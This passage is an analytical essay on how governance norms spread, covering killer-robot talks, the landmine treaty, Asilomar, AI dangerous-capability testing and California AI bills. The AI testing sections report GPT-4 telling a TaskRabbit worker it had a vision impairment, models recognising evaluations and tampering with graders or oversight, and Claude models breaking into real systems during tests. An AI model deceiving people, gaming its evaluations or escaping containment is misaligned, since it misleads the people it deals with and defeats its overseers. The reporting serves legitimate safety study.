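The later history of autonomous weapons fits Carpenter's argument. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and colleagues had been calling for a ban since 2007, as Carpenter recounts on the blog Duck of Minerva, but the idea gained international prominence in 2012, when Human Rights Watch took it up and published a report. In 2013 an international campaign began, and governments started discussing the issue at the United Nations (UN). The issue itself had not changed, so the gatekeeper's support probably made a difference. But American drone strikes had also become controversial by 2012, and Human Rights Watch may have chosen the issue because the timing was favorable.

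### Which harms travel best

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that international networks of activists are most effective when they campaign against bodily harm to vulnerable people or the denial of legal equality of opportunity. They said campaigns against bodily harm are especially effective when a short, clear chain of causes leads to someone responsible.

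One claim is that campaigns are more likely to succeed when a short causal chain links the harm to someone responsible. Torture fits this claim well because a government employs the torturer who harms the prisoner, while poverty fits badly because nobody in particular causes it. Campaigners can sometimes shorten the chain. Babies in poor countries fell ill when mothers mixed infant formula with dirty water, and activists in the 1970s blamed Nestlé's marketing instead of the water supply.

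Keck and Sikkink describe both a success and a failure in campaigns against customs that injured girls. Campaigns against foot-binding in China succeeded around 1900, after Chinese reformers came to see it as a national embarrassment. Missionaries in Kenya tried to stop the genital cutting of Kikuyu girls in the 1920s, but nationalists defended the practice against colonial interference. The type of harm therefore can't explain the different outcomes.

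Other vulnerable groups have waited decades for support. *New human rights issues* gives the example of the Dalits, whom India's caste system treated as untouchable. Human rights gatekeepers long neglected them, although they number about 160 million in India alone and suffer both violence and unequal treatment. Keck and Sikkink's claim is best read as one about a campaign's chances of success, and nobody has measured how much a clear bodily harm improves those chances.

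### The landmine treaty

For most of the twentieth century, armies saw anti-personnel mines as ordinary weapons and a cheap way to protect borders and positions. In 1992 Human Rights Watch and five other organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which more than a thousand groups eventually joined.

The campaigners shifted the discussion from the military usefulness of mines to the harm they did to farmers and children years after a war ended. ICRC surgeons supplied figures from field hospitals, and photographs showed people who had lost legs. Campaigners also compared mines with chemical weapons, which governments already regarded as unacceptable because they kill indiscriminately. The campaigners exaggerated at times, since some of the data did not support their claim that most victims were civilians. But the injuries were easy to recognise and easy to trace to mines.

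Campaigners also disputed the military value of landmines. In 1996 the ICRC published a study by a retired British officer, endorsed by other commanders, which concluded that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war. This let sympathetic governments support a ban without appearing to weaken their armies.

Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines first took the issue to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its 1996 review conference agreed only to tighter restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. In the negotiations that followed, only states that accepted this goal had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle disagreements. The United States sought exceptions, including one for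 Korea, but could not block the treaty and did not sign it. China, India and Russia stayed out of the negotiations.

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that opposition from great powers can help a new norm take off. In the campaign to ban landmines, smaller states saw a chance to lead, and campaigners praised them instead of shaming the states that lagged behind. Petrova finds the same pattern in the campaign for the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. Since both campaigns succeeded, they cannot show how often praise fails.

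The ban almost stopped the trade in mines and greatly reduced their use, but its success depended heavily on how much military value states saw in mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, because they wanted mines for defence against Russia.

### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, borrowed much of its strategy from the landmine campaign. Human Rights Watch backed it from the start, and the UN secretary-general later supported it. Its name was memorable but made the danger sound like science fiction, and some governments replied that the discussion was premature.

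Autonomous weapons are also harder to describe than mines. A mine is an object that anyone can recognise, whereas autonomy is a function that can be added to many weapons. A drone may rely on a human pilot one day and choose its own targets the next. Autonomous weapons also do not leave a distinctive injury, and blame for the harm they cause is spread among commanders, manufacturers and programmers.

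Campaigners against autonomous weapons argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. That argument weakens as the technology improves, and defenders of the weapons say machines may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. The ethical objection that no machine should decide to kill a person does not depend on accuracy, but it gives the public no victims to picture.

The biggest difference between autonomous weapons and mines is the military value of autonomy. An autonomous drone can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link, react faster than a human operator and reduce the number of soldiers needed. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer lists this value among the reasons regulation is so hard to agree on. The admission is more convincing because Sauer favours binding rules and belongs to an organisation that co-founded the campaign.

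Wide support among governments has not been enough to overcome these difficulties. In 2023, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The total fell to 161 in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and to 156 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It had recovered to 163 by October 2026. Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, and China, India and Israel abstained. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also abstained, a year before they gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines.

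Voting for a resolution commits a government to little, but many governments also support a treaty. Midway through the November 2026 talks, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted about half the world's governments in favour. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, only about a third of states had backed a landmine ban when that campaign reached its tipping point. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the landmine supporters had agreed on a total ban and the 98 states have not agreed on what their treaty would prohibit.

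### Where the talks stand

The campaign against autonomous weapons has also stayed much longer in the CCW, where any one country can block a decision. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after a single failed attempt. Opponents of autonomous weapons had already stayed for two conference cycles when that article appeared, and they were still there in November 2026.

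Before the review conference in Geneva, government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but had not decided whether the rules would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a treaty. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

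Most states at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text no longer specified that the result would be binding, but it still directed states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By 3:30 a.m., the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

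The final mandate gives the experts two years to draft an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one. Members have at least committed to writing a text, but Russia or the United States can block its adoption in 2028 because a single country can stop any agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

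Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. However, a treaty made elsewhere would probably lack the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The landmine treaty lacked them too and still changed what many armies did. But armies that gave up mines believed they were losing little, and few generals think that about autonomous drones.

### Asilomar: scientists who limited themselves

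Sometimes the people whom a rule would restrict propose it themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

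About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. Some participants, including James Watson, opposed such rules. On the last evening, lawyers explained that researchers might be sued if someone fell ill, and according to several accounts this changed minds.

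The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. The NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than scientists had feared.

Several circumstances made the 1970s restrictions on recombinant DNA research possible. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them at universities, and nobody yet had products to protect. A delay of a few months did little harm. Researchers could use weakened bacteria as a safeguard, which let most research continue, and one public funder could enforce the rules without a new law. Many scientists also preferred guidelines to legislation, and they lobbied against the bills Congress considered in 1977, none of which passed.

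The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting to apply the new genetics to weapons. The NIH guidelines that followed did not bind private companies such as Genentech, founded in 1976. Hardly anyone outside science took part in the conference, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium on some of the research. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council paused some of Harvard's planned research in 1976 and asked a panel of residents to review it. The panel allowed the work with extra precautions, and the city made the NIH rules binding on everyone there, including companies.

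Critics doubt that Asilomar is a good template for other technologies. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that scientists had defined the problem as keeping organisms inside laboratories, so the public never got to ask what the technology was for. Berg, whose doubt was more practical, wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies.

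Other attempts at self-restraint failed because one person or team refused to go along. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements that could help someone build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published theirs anyway because they did not want to lose credit for their discovery. In 2015 scientists at an international meeting said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later, He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in China. Artificial intelligence researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and endorsed 23 principles, but no funder was prepared to withdraw money from a company that broke them.

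### Which explanations survive

The burden on those who must obey explains more of these outcomes than anything else, and the case of blinding lasers supports this too. Members of the CCW banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely, under the same consensus rule that has held up talks on autonomous weapons. There was no mass campaign and there were few victims to photograph, although people could easily imagine going blind. The United States first opposed the ban but later led support for it. It then won a dispute over the wording, so the ban covered only weapons designed to blind permanently and did not restrict its other military lasers.

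Governments can change their minds about how much they would lose by accepting a rule. Campaigners persuaded them that mines mattered less than generals said, but some decided otherwise after Russia invaded Ukraine. A ban doesn't prove that a weapon was useless, so low military value helps explain the ban only if the evidence for it predates the decision, as the 1996 study of mines did.

The choice of forum matters mostly when a powerful country objects. It let the landmine treaty go ahead without the United States, but it was unimportant for lasers because no great power wanted to defend them. A gatekeeper's support seems to help an issue get onto the agenda, but autonomous weapons have had that support since 2012 without getting a treaty. Gatekeepers may also prefer causes they expect to win, which would make their support look more effective than it is. The weakest explanation is that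 support from a third of states is enough to bring in the rest, at least where the holdouts have a veto.

There are too few cases to separate the effect of the forum from that of the weapon's military value. If the states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiate one outside the CCW, the conduct of the countries that refuse to sign will be a useful test of the forum's effect. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but hardly used mines for decades afterwards. If the main military powers showed similar restraint with a weapon they value far more, it would be reasonable to attribute more of the landmine ban's success to the choice of forum.

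## How testing AI models for dangerous capabilities became expected practice

Talks on autonomous weapons have stalled because the strongest armies would have to give up so much under a ban. AI developers give up far less by testing their models for dangerous capabilities, because they can usually still sell a product afterwards. Outsiders had rarely tested commercial models this way before 2023, but by mid-2025 the European Union had included the practice in its guidance on complying with the AI Act.

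### The first outside test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. ARC's testing team wanted to know whether the model could copy itself onto another server and earn enough money to keep running there. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the team's leader, Barnes, describes its method. The testers thought about the easiest way for a model to seize power, picked out the hardest steps and turned them into tasks. When the model failed a task, they considered whether a better tool would have helped and, if so, supplied it and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to use the web, so a person browsed on its instructions. The testers also corrected some mistakes they thought further training would remove, because they wanted to find the most the model might be able to do.

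In one test, GPT-4 used the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. Even so, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concluded that the versions it tested could not replicate on their own.

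Mezha.Media reported that ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of the task, and never saw the final version. OpenAI called the evaluation preliminary and the risk speculative, and had made no public promise about what it would do if the model passed. Barnes argued that a company should instead have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, because using a dangerous model internally could be almost as risky as releasing it.

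### A name and a procedure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) gave the practice its name. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC, universities and think tanks. They distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to do harm. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, manipulation, acquiring weapons and recognising when someone is testing the model. They defined extreme harm as something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it misbehaved.

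ARC had made one check, shortly before a release. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test at regular intervals during training, delay or pause training if results were bad enough, and test again after release. They also wanted lawmakers to require outside audits. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards that included such tests and outside scrutiny, with government enforcement and possibly licences. Several of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though according to the paper not every author endorsed every claim.

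### Companies write their own rules

Barnes's team, by then called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer publish a responsible scaling policy stating what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, crediting ARC Evals with the idea. Anthropic modelled the policy's levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's most notable commitment as a promise to pause scaling, or delay releases, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

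The policies made test results a reason to act, which they had not been in the GPT-4 evaluation. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the team's case for the idea, now published by METR, had also called for letting outsiders verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and for safeguards against rushed or opaque changes to the policy. The companies mostly kept decisions about both for themselves. Safety advocates disagreed about whether the policies were an advance. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) lists two posts on the forum LessWrong titled "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

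### Governments become testers

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan founded one in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that all three put safety evaluations at the centre of their work and that none had regulatory powers, so an institute that found a model dangerous could not stop its release. The institutes also depended on companies for early access, and some critics thought this closeness might affect their impartiality.

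At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*), and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework for staying below it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

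This promise was stronger than anything most of the signatories had said before, and they included companies in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. But every company set its own thresholds, and the text only asked them to consider outside testing "as appropriate". By spring 2025 about a dozen companies had published frameworks.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them but says little about how, so the European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice. Independent experts led the working groups, nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, and the final version appeared in July 2025. Two of these experts had helped to start the norm of testing for dangerous capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of Shevlane and colleagues' paper, chaired one group, and Markus Anderljung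 was vice-chair of another.

A company that signs the code commits to having qualified evaluators test its models for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the evaluators should get enough computing power and staff, information such as earlier test results, and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. The code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. The company should also bring in independent outside evaluators for each new model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

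OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter on safety. Meta declined, so it has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

The code gave outside testers the time and access that ARC had lacked in 2023. It did not adopt Shevlane and colleagues' suggestion that an auditor or regulator might one day have to approve a risky training run. The exemption for similar models may also matter a great deal, because a company that releases small improvements every few months could argue that each model is similar to the last.

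### From a test to a release

Anthropic's framework shows how a test result is supposed to affect a decision. One threat it covers is someone using a model to make a biological weapon, and Anthropic sets separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with new ones.

In a November 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5.2, specialists worked on hard research problems with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main figures in his blog review of the results, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the sixteen people who worked on it said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the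 model often misjudged how new or important an idea was.

Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that the company had not said what score would have been high enough, which left people to judge what the results meant.

The lower threshold, help with known weapons, already determined the safeguards. Since May 2025 Anthropic has protected its strongest models as if they had crossed it, using tighter security and classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers. The last step was to decide who should get which version. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has strict safeguards, while Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model, has looser ones for biology and cybersecurity.

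Developers sometimes decide to delay a model's release. *Claude Mythos*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (April 2026), describes how Anthropic found that an earlier Mythos model could discover serious flaws in almost any software, and gave it only to selected partners so that they could fix their systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June. He estimates that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

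The chain can also fail in a way that no evaluation of the model would detect. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had a test, a threshold and a required safeguard, but for eleven months nobody noticed that part of the safeguard was switched off.

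### The people who carried it, and who paid them

A fairly small group of people took the norm from one institution to the next. According to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano founded ARC, co-wrote the 2023 paper, headed safety at the American government's institute from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Jade Leung, another co-author of the 2023 paper, moved from OpenAI to the British institute. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before ARC, and her team became an independent organisation, METR, at the end of 2023.

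METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It has also helped companies write their safety policies, as METR (2025) reports, and contributed to standards for the independence of outside evaluators. Eichhorn had similar roles in anaesthesia, which probably helped the monitoring rules spread quickly. The drawback is that METR sometimes assesses companies against a kind of policy that it invented and helped them write.

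METR does not accept money from AI companies, but it accepts free access to their models and credits for using them. It depends on donations, including a large grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung works, has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. According to Araujo and colleagues, the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024, while the British one had around £100 million and dozens of researchers.

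This funding makes the norm's spread across many institutions weaker evidence of broad agreement than it appears, because some of the same people were persuading one another in different jobs. The funding doesn't show that the norm serves the donors' interests.

### Immature measurement

It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of fifty, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes two hundred has a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Testers can make more attempts, but they also have to guess which tools and instructions an attacker will use. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, which had been available for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved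 its results.

Testers deal with this by leaving a margin. Barnes's team corrected the model's errors by hand so that a safety conclusion would not depend on a weakness someone might soon fix. This works as long as the model still fails, but models now pass tests that were meant to be hard. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish one model from the next.

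Anthropic said in a post that a model's safety scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and that a test made of single questions can miss someone who extracts harmful information gradually (summarised by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Measurement is weakest for the risk that first worried ARC, that powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. METR's Ajeya Cotra writes in a personal essay that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and worries that talk of auditing and verification has got ahead of the science (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

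The objection is strong against anyone who treats a passed test as proof of safety, which Shevlane and colleagues had warned against. It is a much weaker reason not to test, because tests can still find dangerous capabilities, as they did with Mythos, which went to defenders first as a result.

### Tests that the developer runs or controls

Companies run most of the tests on their own models and publish the results. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's view that the problem lies in company culture as well as rules.

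Outside review is the usual remedy, and several reviews in 2026 showed its uses and limits. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

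For a second review, four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and METR could say when the redactions affected its conclusions. The redactions covered the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this evidence could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

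Both reviews criticised a company that could have refused to cooperate, which is good evidence that METR was not simply trying to please it. But outsiders have to take the redacted evidence on trust. METR also disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and it now requires staff in that position to withdraw. State inspectors would also be tempted by industry jobs, as the history of Boeing's regulator suggests, but they could not lose access for being too critical.

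### Models that notice the test

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model might behave well because it recognised that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic also said that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems used to grade or oversee them (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*).

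Barnes had suggested a way to test a company's safety training. Researchers would deliberately train a model to scheme in hidden notes while writing friendly answers, then give it to a company that could see only the answers. If the company's training did not remove the scheming, nobody should rely on it. To avoid creating something dangerous, the researchers could use a harmless habit instead, such as sarcastic remarks in the notes. Experiments like this can expose a bad method, but a method that succeeds in them might still fail on a model that is better at hiding.

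Testing has already caused harm. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million and found no other case as serious. Shevlane and colleagues had listed harm during testing as a hazard, and testers of more capable models will need stricter containment than ARC did when the model it was testing wrote to a TaskRabbit worker.

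### Thresholds that companies can move

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which dropped the promise to stop alone if it could not make its models safe enough. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety plans, and requires senior approval for big advances in capability. It also separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says it broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

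Amodei defended the change in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He argued that Anthropic needs flexibility, that a company at the frontier has more power to raise the industry's standards, and that the Mythos delay and the company's support for state laws had both been expensive. Those sacrifices are real, but a company that keeps to its aims only when it judges the sacrifice worthwhile is not bound by a rule. The original pledge was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company.

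The threshold for automated AI research shows how much room a company has to decide whether it has met its own safety thresholds. Anthropic updated this one between its February and August reports. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and Cotra thought the "dramatic acceleration" described in the policy had already happened. Anthropic decided in its report on Mythos 5.2 that the model did not trigger the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz disputed. In its securities filing of 10 November, however, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

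Other changes have made the requirements stricter. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. It now requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. The first review addresses Barnes's earlier concern about internal use. The policy also requires those who want to go ahead to show that doing so is safe enough, which NASA's managers failed to require before *Challenger*'s last launch. Its effectiveness will depend on whether reviewers are willing to reject weak cases.

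### The charge that testing favours incumbents

Employees of the leading companies helped write the founding papers, so critics suspect that the rules protect those companies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a related theory, that industry leaders want to slow a race in which they are spending more than they can recover. The essay doubts that AI will act on motives of its own and expects the real dangers to be more familiar than the warnings imply.

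The rules do not yet give incumbents much protection. Few small companies could afford to train a model that crosses the EU's computing threshold, and California's SB 53 applies its stricter requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Meta, one of the richest incumbents, refused to sign the European code. The rules may protect incumbents more over time, though, as cheaper computing brings smaller companies over the threshold and they have to arrange outside testing too.

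### How far the norm has come

Testing for dangerous capabilities has reached what Finnemore and Sikkink call the cascade stage among the leading Western developers. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an outside assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Companies now seldom dispute the need to test, but they do argue about whether their tests were good enough. They have not internalised the norm, because advocates still have to press for access and each company still negotiates the terms. The norm's reach is also limited, since the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose powerful models anyone can download, did not sign the Seoul commitments.

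The same evidence supports less hopeful interpretations. Developers have commercial reasons to measure what their models can do, and a frightening result can serve as advertising, so they might have done much of this testing without any norm. The EU may also explain more of the adoption since 2025 than imitation does. Or the frameworks may be largely symbolic, like the chemical industry's codes, with companies publishing documents instead of restraining themselves. The Mythos delay is evidence against that last interpretation, but it is one case, and the company made the decision itself.

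Holding back a model because of a test result is a separate norm that is still emerging. For a while Anthropic was like the firm in Granovetter's example that adopts a rule whatever other firms do. It has since separated what it will do alone from what it thinks every firm should do, and its most expensive promise now depends on other firms acting too.

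## How AI safety bills became law in the United States, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their safety tests if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold, which now determines who has to obey AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

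These laws are a useful test of the theories about timing because none of them followed an AI catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed California's first attempt and signed a much weaker bill exactly a year later.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training began, developers needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. They also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

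OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill. The legislature passed it in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which would have made it awkward for him to veto every later bill.

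### The governor's experts

Newsom then asked three prominent academics and policy experts to advise the state. One was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had argued in 2024 that highly committal policies needed strong evidence. The report kept that principle but accepted more kinds of evidence, including simulations and the history of other industries. It noted that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

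Bommasani and colleagues relied mainly on the histories of the internet, tobacco and oil. The engineers who designed the early internet expected a small group of trusted users. By the time a student's runaway program infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day in 1988, the weak security was hard to replace. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking, and a mild federal warning displaced stronger state rules. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should draw on companies' expertise but have outsiders check the companies' claims, an approach they called "trust but verify".

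In all three histories, the government acted too late. None of the main cases involved early rules that turned out stricter than necessary, as the rules on recombinant DNA did, so the comparison can't show that acting early is usually better. This limitation matters less because Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would do little damage if the danger proved exaggerated. They said they were not arguing for or against any bill, but warned that the chance to set rules might not last.

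Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he expanded it along the lines of the report.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Kingdon's theory predicts that a successful bill will reuse measures people drafted earlier, and SB 53 did. It took its computing threshold, published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and public computing cluster from SB 1047, but left out that bill's most demanding clauses.

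| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; the state could sue for damages | No general duty of care; developers must follow their own framework and not mislead the public |
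| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
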